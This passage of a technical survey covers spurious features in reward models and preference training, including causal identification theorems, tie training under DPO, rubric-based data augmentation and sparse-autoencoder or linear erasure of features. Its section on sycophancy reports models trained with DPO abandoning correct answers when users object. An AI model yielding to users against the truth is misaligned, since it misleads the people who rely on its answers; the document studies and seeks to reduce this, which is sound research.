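Their first theorem assumes a known stand-in $S$ for the spurious feature, such as the length of the answer. An invertible function generates the text from hidden variables. Some of these, $Z_S$, depend on $S$, and the rest, $Z_C$, are independent of it. The main assumption is that $S$ has a rich enough influence. For any region $A$ of hidden values that can't be described by $Z_C$ alone, there must be two values of $S$ for which

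$$P(Z \in A \mid S = s_1) \neq P(Z \in A \mid S = s_2)$$

By the theorem, a representation can then recover $Z_C$ exactly if it is independent of $S$ and belongs to a model that reproduces the distribution of the data. The main step of the proof is by contradiction. If the representation depended on $Z_S$, some range of its values would correspond to such a region $A$, and the probability of that range would change with $S$. That can't happen, because the representation is independent of $S$.

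The theorem has the same drawback as the length corrections because it separates variables by whether they depend on $S$, not by whether they are relevant to the reward. If longer answers tend to have better explanations, the quality of the explanation becomes part of $Z_S$.

Ng and colleagues turned the theorem into a method called CARD. It trains an encoder and decoder to reconstruct the text while penalising dependence between $Z_C$ and $S$. It then trains a reward model on $Z_C$ alone. On artificial data with known hidden variables, the recovered and true versions of $Z_C$ predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

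They also planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in answers to factual questions, mostly in correct answers to users who already had the right answer in mind, and then varied how often it appeared in the test. In a second experiment, the models classified shoe reviews as positive or negative after training on positive reviews that mentioned colour and negative ones that mentioned size. The table gives the lowest accuracy across all test sets in each experiment.

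| Reward model | Planted agreement | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD avoids the worst failures but is still not very accurate. This may be unavoidable with the shoe reviews, because sentiment and topic went together in training, so a representation completely independent of topic would lose sentiment as well. The experiments used small language models from 2018 and 2019 and did not include policy training.

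### A bias that every rater shares

The second theorem does without the stand-in and uses differences between raters. Rater $k$'s reward is

$$R_k = W^{(k)} Z_{A_k} + \varepsilon_k$$

where $A_k$ is the set of hidden variables that this rater responds to, $W^{(k)}$ is the list of weights on them and $\varepsilon_k$ is independent noise. The theorem says that the data determine the variables that all raters share, under four assumptions:

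- The distribution of a rater's rewards determines the parameters of that distribution.
- The hidden variables vary in as many independent directions as there are variables.
- The possible weights vary in just as many directions.
- The chance that a rater's weights exactly cancel for some combination of the variables in $A_k$ is zero.

Two more conditions must hold for the shared variables to be the core ones. Every rater must respond to every core feature, and no spurious feature can affect every rater. Suppose one rater responds to correctness, clarity and lists, and another to correctness, clarity and jargon. They share only correctness and clarity, so the method drops lists and jargon without anyone having to name them.

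If the second rater likes lists too, lists become a shared variable and the method keeps them. Ng and colleagues say that a spurious factor everyone considers can't be distinguished from a causal one, because both lead to the same choices. This is a practical problem because many people seem to like lists, bold type and longer answers. The planted phrase would cause the same problem. It was associated with preferred answers regardless of who judged them, so the data look as if every rater liked it.

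The other condition can also fail. If one rater doesn't notice factual errors, accuracy no longer affects every rater's judgments, and the method may drop it. Adding raters makes a spurious feature less likely to affect them all, but it also makes it more likely that one of them overlooks a core feature. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a known stand-in, so they have no results on this tradeoff with real raters.

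The CausalRM paper has its own theorem, with a proof much like that of Ng and colleagues' first theorem. It assumes that the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and that the learned representation is independent of the environment. But CausalRM trains without environment labels, and no term in its objective enforces that independence. The theorem therefore describes conditions under which the core features could be recovered, but doesn't guarantee that CausalRM recovers them.

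### Raters with different aims

Raters can also differ because they want different things. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyze preference learning like a medical study, in which the prompt and its two answers are the treatment and the rater's choice is the outcome. They aim to predict what a rater would have chosen if shown a different prompt and answers. One condition for this is unconfoundedness, which means that no unobserved factor affects both which texts a rater sees and how the rater judges them.

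This condition can easily fail when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and are more likely to want technical answers. Suppose experts write 90% of the specialised questions and choose the more technical answer 80% of the time, while other users choose it 20% of the time. In the pooled data, the technical answer wins 74% of comparisons on these questions. A reward model would learn that figure and apply it to a patient who asks a specialised question, although the patient would probably prefer the plainer answer.

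If the rater's aim is known, the reward model can make a separate prediction for each aim, but it still needs examples in which people with each aim judge each type of prompt. The original Anthropic-HH data, which the planted test also uses, contain no such examples because raters judged one half of the prompts only for helpfulness and the other half only for harmlessness. All three of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's designs failed when aim and prompt type were completely confounded in this way.

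Different aims also complicate the search for features that all raters share. Someone judging helpfulness may ignore a danger that someone judging harmlessness considers decisive. If each rater relies on a core feature that the other ignores, a method that keeps only shared features would drop both. Ng and colleagues' approach therefore works best when raters have the same aim but different biases.

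Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to raters at random. This would break the link between raters' aims and the prompts they judge, though it would not reveal a taste that all raters share. Where nobody has recorded the raters' aims, they suggest asking people to explain their choices.

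## Hotel recommendations and training on tied pairs

Liu and colleagues used tied pairs to make a reward model ignore features that nobody had named. Moya and colleagues used ties for the same purpose and also derived how much weight a system puts on a spurious feature and how much ties reduce that weight. Their main test used a small language model that recommends hotels.

Each example describes a user and two hotels, and the model must pick the better hotel. A program computes each hotel's true value from its price, its distance from the user's destination, its star rating and, depending on the user, its amenities. Seven other attributes don't affect the true value: street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. But they have a correlation of 0.99 with it in the training data, so better hotels have newer buildings, bigger lobbies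 and more staff. The label is always the hotel with the higher true value, so the seven attributes are coincidental features.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 of these pairs. The model then chose correctly in 92% of new pairs of the same kind. Accuracy fell to 74% when the seven attributes were random, and to 64% when better hotels had the older buildings and smaller lobbies.

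### Training without a reward model

The hotel model learned through direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. DPO treats the policy's change in behaviour as a score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding probability for a frozen reference policy, usually the starting model. The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely. DPO puts these scores into the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

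Suppose the starting model gives each hotel a probability of 0.5, and training raises the better one to 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the hotel test, the better hotel scores $0.1\ln 1.6 = 0.05$ and the other scores $0.1\ln 0.4 = -0.09$. This lead of 0.14 lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.63. With a small $\beta$, the policy therefore has to move far from its starting point to lower the loss substantially.

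DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no quality head to keep or length head to discard. Changes to the training data need no adaptation to work with DPO.

### Where the spurious weight comes from

Moya and colleagues analyse a simplified policy in which a weighted sum of features determines how likely each answer is. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and $\theta$ the change in the weights since training began. The loss on one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)$. With $\beta = 1$ and starting weights of zero, this is also the loss of a reward model with a fixed encoder and a linear head, so the result applies to both kinds of training.

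As long as the leads are small, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac z4$, and the average slope of the loss is

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, which measures how much each feature differs within pairs and how much differences in separate features tend to occur together. The weights converge to the point where the gradient is zero, which satisfies $\Sigma\theta = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu$.

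Now take one core feature and one spurious feature, each scaled so that its squared difference averages 1, and write $\rho$ for the average product of the two differences (roughly their correlation). The condition becomes two equations:

$$\theta_c + \rho\,\theta_s = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu_c, \qquad \rho\,\theta_c + \theta_s = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu_s$$

Solving them for the spurious weight gives

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

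The paper attributes the spurious weight to two sources. The term with $\mu_s$ is mean bias, which arises when chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average. The term with $\rho\mu_c$ is correlation leakage, which the paper describes as weight leaking from core features into spurious ones. That description is misleading in the usual case, where chosen answers have more of the core feature and the two features rise together, because the minus sign then makes leakage lower the spurious weight.

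The table works this out for $\beta = 1$, $\mu_c = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.5$.

| Mean bias $\mu_s$ | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.07 | −0.53 |

In the first row, the chosen answer's average lead is $0.67 \times 0.4 + 0.27 \times 0.3 = 0.35$. If the spurious average changes sign after training, the lead drops to 0.19.

### When more data cannot help

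More pairs from the same source don't change $\mu$ or $\Sigma$, so they don't change the spurious weight either. Moya and colleagues prove that some of the error under distribution shift therefore remains even with unlimited data. They also prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only for an exact coincidence such as $\mu_s = \rho\mu_c$ in the second row.

That coincidence can arise in ordinary settings. Suppose lobby size differs between two hotels by $\rho$ times their difference in quality, plus unrelated noise, and the label depends only on quality. Then $\mu_s = \rho\mu_c$, however strong the correlation. Lobby size adds no information about the label beyond what quality provides, so the best predictor ignores it. The claim about unlimited data applies to spurious features only if they carry information about the label that the core features, as the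 model represents them, do not.

The paper's experiment with a small neural network meets this condition. A hidden quality determines which item tends to win. According to the listed settings, ten core features each measure the quality with a noise of 1, while a spurious shortcut measures six times the quality with a noise of 0.15. Averaging the core features would give the quality to within about 0.3, but the shortcut gives it to within about 0.03, so even a perfect learner would use the shortcut. When the shortcut's correlation with quality reversed, accuracy was about 25% whether the network had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

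The hotel test probably also meets the condition. A small model has to infer the true value from a paragraph of prose, whereas any of several spurious attributes nearly determines it. Incomplete training may also contribute. The first update moves each weight in proportion to $\mu$, so the spurious weight rises even if its final value is zero. With $\rho = 0.99$, gradient descent in the simplified model then corrects the balance between the two weights about 200 times more slowly than it raises them together. The hotel model trained on each pair only once, so longer training could help with this part of the problem.

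### Ties with random labels

Tie training leaves the loss alone and adds pairs to the data:

1. Find two answers to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in spurious features.
2. Flip a coin to decide which one to label as chosen.
3. Mix these pairs with the ordinary ones.

The two possible outcomes of a random label have unequal effects on training. Suppose spurious features give one answer a lead of 2. Training strengthens the spurious weights with a force proportional to $1-\sigma(2) = 0.12$ if the coin flip selects that answer, and weakens them with a force proportional to 0.88 if it selects the other. On average, the weights shrink until the lead is gone. The core features are the same in both answers, so training on the tie doesn't directly change their weights.

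Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs and $v$ the average squared spurious difference in the ties, compared with 1 in the ordinary pairs. The coin flips make the ties' average difference zero, so ties only add to the spurious entry of $\Sigma$. Solving the two equations again gives

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,v}$$

With 75% ordinary pairs and $v = 5$, the extra term in the denominator is 1.67. If $\rho = 0$, the spurious weight falls to $1/2.67 = 0.375$ of its former size, which matches the upper limit that Moya and colleagues derive for the general case:

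$$\frac{\lVert\theta_s^{\text{with ties}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_s^{\text{without}}\rVert} \le \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,v}$$

The weights on correlated spurious features shrink further. In the first row of the table above, the spurious weight would fall from 0.27 to 0.08, and the core weight would rise from 0.67 to 0.76, close to the 0.80 it has when the spurious weight is zero.

With many features, the general limit also needs an assumption that rules out sets of ties that could strengthen the pull towards spurious features. Ties put pressure only on features that differ between the tied answers.

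### Results on the hotels

For the hotel test, a program found pairs of hotels with nearly equal true value, then randomly chose which hotel got the best spurious attributes and which got the worst. The researchers called these ties informative. In uninformative ties, the spurious attributes followed the small remaining difference in true value. Ties made up 30% of the training pairs.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
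|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The ties were added to the 5,000 ordinary pairs, so extra training could explain some of the improvement, but not why informative ties did 10 points better than the same number of uninformative ones in the last column.

Oddly, the model with informative ties did better on reversed attributes than on random ones. A small remaining spurious weight would explain this. Reversed attributes closely track the true value in reverse, so they shrink the score gaps between hotels by a similar fraction and seldom change which hotel scores higher. Random attributes can raise the worse hotel's score enough to put it ahead when the two are close.

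In a separate series of runs, raising the share of ties in the data from 0% to 10% improved accuracy on reversed attributes by 11.4 points, about half of the gain from raising it to 50%.

### Who decides that two answers are equal

Training on tied pairs reduces the weight on features that predict the label for the wrong reason, even if nobody has identified those features. For example, ties between hotels with lobbies of different sizes reduce the weight on lobby size. The method does require someone who can tell that two answers are equally good.

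This is a problem for features that sway raters. Suppose a rater likes a list as much as one extra correct fact. That rater will judge a plain answer with three correct facts and a list with two to be tied. Training on the pair pushes their scores together, which gives lists the same weight the rater gives them. The ties have to come from a better judge than the one who provided the original labels, such as an expert who checks the facts, or from a rule the designers impose. Moya and colleagues say that building ties systematically at scale remains an open problem.

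### Choosing which ties to use

Training on a tie changes nothing if the policy already scores both answers equally, so much of a large collection may be wasted. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, look for the most useful ties. Their simpler rule takes a policy trained on ordinary pairs, computes its lead $m$ on every candidate tie and keeps the ties with the largest leads in either direction. If the spurious differences follow a suitable Gaussian distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a lead of 2 should then be about 12 times as useful as one with a lead of 0.5. Another rule, which needs more computation, also estimates the direction in which each tie would change the weights, because a few ties increase the reliance on spurious features.

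They tested both rules on a new version of the hotel task and on real pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with emojis added so that the safe answer usually had more. With 500 ties and a reversed correlation, the simpler rule reached 92.1% on hotels, compared with 74.6% for ties picked at random. On emojis it reached 68.4%, compared with 59.3%. The more complex rule did about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis.

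The simpler rule could backfire if some of the supposed ties are not equal. A policy also gives a large lead to an answer that is better, so the rule would tend to select those unequal pairs. The experiments largely avoid this because the researchers made each tie by changing only the spurious part of an answer.

### Other changes to the data

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, gives ties a target probability of 0.5 instead of a random label. The loss is the same when averaged over many random labels. RRM differs more in its choice of ties. Both answers in a tied pair are responses to other prompts, so nobody has to judge whether they are equally good.

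CROME, from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds ties of this kind and also tells the reward model what should matter. It prepares the extra data in four steps:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy or conciseness.
2. It rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities, and the better version gets the preferred label.
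3. The program puts pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong.

The table compares reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The last two rows describe policies trained with DPO using each reward model.

| Measure | Standard | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average accuracy | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
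| Accuracy when the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy after changes that preserve meaning | 60.0% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| Policy's win rate, adjusted for length | 52.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% |
| Average length of policy's answers | 3,572 | 3,774 | 3,445 |

CROME's lead is largest when the correct answer is the shorter one, perhaps partly because some of its rewrites made answers more concise. But the policy trained with CROME gave answers only 4% shorter than those of the policy trained with the standard reward model. CROME also improved accuracy on 21 of 23 kinds of change to the text, but accuracy fell by about 31 points when the change was to append code.

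CROME's weak point is its first step. If the language model counts lists as part of clarity, step 2 will train the reward model to score answers with lists higher. Unlike CausalRM, which tries to sort features by training alone, CROME relies on the language model's judgment of which features are core, and on questions of taste it can be no better than that judgment.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) introduces REFORM, which uses a reward model to find its own mistakes and then trains it further on them. The researchers applied it to reward models based on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B and altered the test answers in four ways. On average, the alterations reduced win rates less for models trained with REFORM than for those trained with the standard method or RRM. REFORM found mistakes on preferred answers more effectively than earlier search methods, and mistakes on rejected answers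 about as effectively. A low score counts as a mistake only if the answer is actually good, so this method also depends on a trustworthy judgement from outside the reward model.

### Whether the training method matters

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to reproduce the chosen answers, and with KTO, which learns from answers individually marked as good or bad. They planted spurious patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data, such as an unnecessary date in the correct answers of one dataset. They trained 162 models, one for each combination of three model sizes, nine datasets, three methods and two levels of contamination.

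No method was best throughout. On questions about a document, SFT often scored between 40% and 48%, while DPO and KTO scored between 30% and 34%. On arithmetic problems, DPO and KTO did better. Accuracy often fell as contamination rose to 90%, but in some settings it held steady or improved. The differences between methods may partly reflect how well each one teaches the task, so the change in accuracy from 10% to 90% contamination is a better measure of robustness. No method was consistently best on that measure either.

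### Sycophancy from neutral data

A spurious feature can also be invisible in each individual training pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, objected to the answer in one of 11 ways, and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer. For OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, this sycophancy rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO.

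In almost half of the DPO data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model's answers are better, but it also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on this part of the data alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. With the chosen and rejected labels swapped, the rate was 0.6%.

Yet the researchers found no example of a model giving in. Only 4% of the data were conversations with several turns, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of those. Both answers in those 11 did what the user asked, and the chosen one was simply better written or more complete. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, picked by a method that traces behaviour back to training examples, had little effect.

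This looks like what Moya and colleagues call mean bias, spread very thinly across the chosen answers. Each one presumably carries a faint trace of the model that wrote it, and the traces add up because they always point the same way. The contrast between the two writers matters more than the chosen answers. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that contrast good and bad answers produced at least as much as DPO. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the log of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the result.

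To cancel this trace, a tied pair would need two equally good answers, one from each writer, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters probably couldn't write many that qualify. Varying the writers is more practical. The other main part of the OLMo data used answers from 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and training on it alone caused less than half of the increase.

Other work supports the idea of a hidden trace. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 pairs from a pool of 740,000 based on how a model's probabilities shifted when it was prompted to be sycophantic. DPO on those pairs made models more sycophantic than DPO on randomly selected pairs did. The paper's method, SALVE, can use such data to find a prompt that describes the hidden trait, so developers can look for the trait before training.

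*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) seems to contradict this. It scored training examples by how far they point along a sycophancy direction in a model's representation, and compared preference data with SFT data for three open models. The preference data scored higher than the SFT data only for OLMo 3, at 0.066 against 0.052. But DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and an average score per example can miss a difference that is small but consistent.

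### Natural comparisons

The evidence for tie training comes almost entirely from artificial data. Moya and colleagues used generated features, invented hotels and one language model of about 1 billion parameters. The emoji task has real answers, but the researchers inserted the spurious feature. RRM and CROME trained on ordinary preference datasets, but a higher benchmark score can come from recognising core features better as well as from ignoring spurious ones.

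Natural comparisons are also messier than the hotel comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers in three collections of human preferences, including Anthropic-HH, by how much they validated the user. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but in many pairs both answers were equally validating. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Agreement is a core feature when the user is right and a spurious one when the user is wrong. Training on ties can teach a model to stop rewarding agreement for its own sake, but unless the model also represents whether the user is right, it will reward agreement less in both cases.

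## Occupation, gender and the removal of features inside a trained network

Tied pairs work because they separate the spurious feature from the label. When the training data contain no such pairs, researchers can still find the part of the trained network's representation that encodes the spurious feature and switch that part off. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman.

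The classifier was a linear head on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a classifier that uses only occupation would score 100% on occupation and 50% on gender, and one that uses only gender would score the reverse. The trained classifier scored 61.9% on occupation and 87.4% on gender. In the worst of the four groups, its occupation accuracy was 24.4%.

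### Splitting activations into features

The numbers that a network computes at each layer are called activations. A single one of these numbers often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off can do damage elsewhere. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites a whole vector of activations $x$ as a sum of directions, most of them unused for any given word:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

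Each $v_i$ is a direction of length 1, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

where $\hat x$ is the sum without the error term. The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Marks and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 times as many features as there were numbers in $x$, and trained it on about 2 billion tokens of general text. The error term still accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the activations.

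The training text affects whether the autoencoder learns separate features for gender and occupation. Suppose one direction in the activations stands for "woman" and a perpendicular one for "nurse". The autoencoder can describe a female nurse with two features of strength 1, or with one combined feature of strength 1.41. If every nurse in the training text were a woman, the combined feature would incur a smaller sparsity penalty, and switching off gender would also switch off occupation. General text includes male nurses and women in other jobs, which favors separate features.

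### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues call their procedure SHIFT. It has four steps:

1. A program estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's performance on the training biographies.
2. A person inspects the features that contribute most and judges whether each is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the strength of the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, the classifier trains further on the same biographies with those features switched off.

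For the first step, the program would ideally switch off each feature in turn and measure the change in the loss $m$. There are far too many features for that, so it uses the slope of the loss instead:

$$\text{effect of switching off feature } i \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

If a feature has strength 2 and the slope is −0.3, switching it off should raise the loss by about 0.6. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that takes the slope at ten points between the current strength and zero.

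This step picked out 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the passages that activated it most strongly and looked at which words became more or less likely without it. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in women's biographies.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Occupation, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
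| SHIFT, without further training | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The full procedure did almost as well as training on balanced data. In the fourth row, a program used labels from the balanced set to find the features most responsible for predicting gender. The researchers' own judgements, made without those labels, did as well as the program on average and better for the worst group. The fifth row shows the same kind of selection applied to neurons, the individual numbers in the activations. The researchers gave up on having a person judge the neurons because almost none had a recognisable meaning.

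### Two sources of outside information

Gender and occupation are perfectly correlated in the training biographies, so the biographies alone can't show which one should count. SHIFT gets around this limit by using general text and human judgement. The general text contains gender and occupation in many combinations, which lets the network represent them separately, and a person then decides that only occupation should count. Last-layer retraining needs labelled examples from the rare groups for the same purpose.

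SHIFT should also work on features that sway raters. If raters like lists, features that represent lists will help predict their labels, but an inspector can still switch those features off. Marks and colleagues argue that a signal is a problem because nobody intended it, however well it predicts the labels. The method works only if the inspector doesn't share the raters' taste or follows a rule that overrides it.

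The experiment was an easy test of the human judgment in SHIFT, because the researchers who inspected the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the spurious feature. SHIFT doesn't formally require this knowledge, but someone looking for an unknown spurious feature among 67 candidates might make more mistakes.

### Removing directions during training

The further training in step 4 used biographies in which gender still predicted every label. Even so, gender accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.0%, and worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points. With most of the gender information gone, the classifier could lower its loss mainly by using occupation better.

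Concept ablation fine-tuning uses the same principle. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) remove directions found with sparse autoencoders to steer the fine-tuning of a language model away from misaligned behaviour, as Fein and colleagues describe it. To remove a direction $v$ of length 1, a program replaces each activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

If the first number in $h$ stands for occupation and the second for gender, a female nurse might be represented as $(2, 1)$ and a male nurse as $(2, -1)$. Removing the direction $(0, 1)$ turns both into $(2, 0)$. The later layers then receive the same input for both nurses, so training can't make their outputs differ between the two.

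Removing gender after training can come too late, because a network that could use gender from the start may have learned little about occupation. Removing it during training avoids this, but requires choosing the directions to remove before seeing what the network would have learned. It also requires removing every direction that reveals gender. Otherwise the network will tend to learn to use one that remains, because gender still predicts the label.

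### What linear erasure guarantees

If the spurious feature is known and labelled, removing it doesn't require interpreting the network's features. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for editing a representation so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen concept from it better than by ignoring the representation. Among linear edits with this property, it changes the representation least.

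Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a concept, such as gender, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. The average score that a linear classifier gives to women is the score it would give to women's average representation. If women and men have the same average representation, their average scores are therefore equal. For the usual convex losses, variation around the average can't lower the expected loss, so the classifier does no better than a constant guess.

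The edit has three stages. It rescales the data so that all directions vary equally and independently, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and reverses the rescaling:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $W$ does the rescaling, $W^{+}$ reverses it, and $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the concept.

In a toy case where the concept also correlates with the task, half the people are nurses and half are professors. The first number in the representation is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and the second is 1 for women and −1 for men. If 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the professors are men, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. The formula subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first, then sets the second to 0.

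| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) |
| Male nurse | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) |
| Female professor | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) |
| Male professor | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) |

The first number now averages $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times (-1.8) = 0$ for women and 0 for men, so the guarantee holds. But among nurses alone, you can still tell gender perfectly from this number. Female nurses and male professors, the two largest groups, also now differ by only 0.4, down from 2, so a little noise would mix them up.

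He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this problem is general. If a binary concept is associated with a binary task label, any edit that hides the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each task label also removes all linear signal for the task. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, and the concept remained detectable within task labels for all four image encoders. Their alternative equalises the average representations separately within each task label, which in the toy case would give all nurses one representation and all professors another. On chest X-rays, where chest tubes are strongly associated with collapsed lungs, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE.

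Neither formula would have worked if fitted only to the training biographies used by Marks and colleagues. Gender and occupation have a correlation of 1 there, so equalising the averages of men and women also equalises those of professors and nurses, and every person in the toy case ends up at $(0, 0)$. The version by He and colleagues needs examples of all four combinations of gender and occupation, and the biographies contain only two. A developer could instead fit the formula to other text with gender labels, if the network represents gender along the same direction there.

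The guarantee also holds only for linear classifiers and on the data used to fit the formula. A network's later layers aren't linear and might recover the concept, so Belrose and colleagues also apply the edit at every layer in turn. A reward model usually has a linear head, so one edit just before the head is enough to make the average score the same with and without the feature on the fitted data.

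### Switching off formatting in reward models

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to reduce the effect of formatting on six reward models, all based on Llama 3.1. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting (bold type, lists, headings) and a plain copy of each with the same words. They ranked features by how strongly and consistently the formatting activated them, then switched off the top ten. Unlike SHIFT, this method requires naming the spurious feature first.

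The test was RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer has better formatting than the incorrect one in the Easy part, the same formatting in the Normal part, and worse formatting in the Hard part. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features switched off | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
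| Average formatting difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

If formatting had no effect, accuracy would be about the same in all three columns. The edit reduced the gap between Easy and Hard from 42 points to 30, so it removed less than a third of the effect. It also replaced each edited activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Reconstruction alone changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer, so it may account for some of the difference between the first two rows.

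The same method worked on a reward model based on Gemma, raising Hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8%. It also worked for politeness. Adding polite phrases to the worse answers had lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off the politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

*SAFER* (2025) also uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in a reward model, in this case features related to safety. But it tests them by corrupting or cleaning up the preference data used to train a reward model, instead of editing a trained one.

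### Whether the autoencoder is necessary

Sun and colleagues conclude from the third row of their table that effective debiasing requires sparse features. That comparison is unfair to simpler methods because it subtracts the same vector from every answer's activations, whether or not the answer contains formatting. In front of a linear head, this would shift all scores equally and correct nothing. At earlier layers, it probably pushes the activations outside the range that later layers can handle.

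Fein and colleagues' method is a better baseline. It subtracts the average representation of answers without a feature from the average for matching answers with it, then removes only the component along the resulting direction. This makes the two averages equal, so it satisfies the condition for linear erasure on those examples. Since the matched answers have the same content, it also avoids most of the problems that correlation caused in the toy case. Removing the directions for length, answer position and expressions of doubt together reduces accuracy on a general benchmark no more than removing the length direction alone. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same formatting test, so it is unclear which is better.

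*BiasReducer* gives more direct evidence about ordinary autoencoder features. For named attributes such as length and confidence, the best-matching feature had an average correlation of only 0.26 with the attribute. The researchers raised this to 0.55 by training the autoencoder to reserve one feature for each attribute, using measured differences between answers and deliberate rewrites. They then edited only the reward head, reducing its weight along a direction associated with the attribute.

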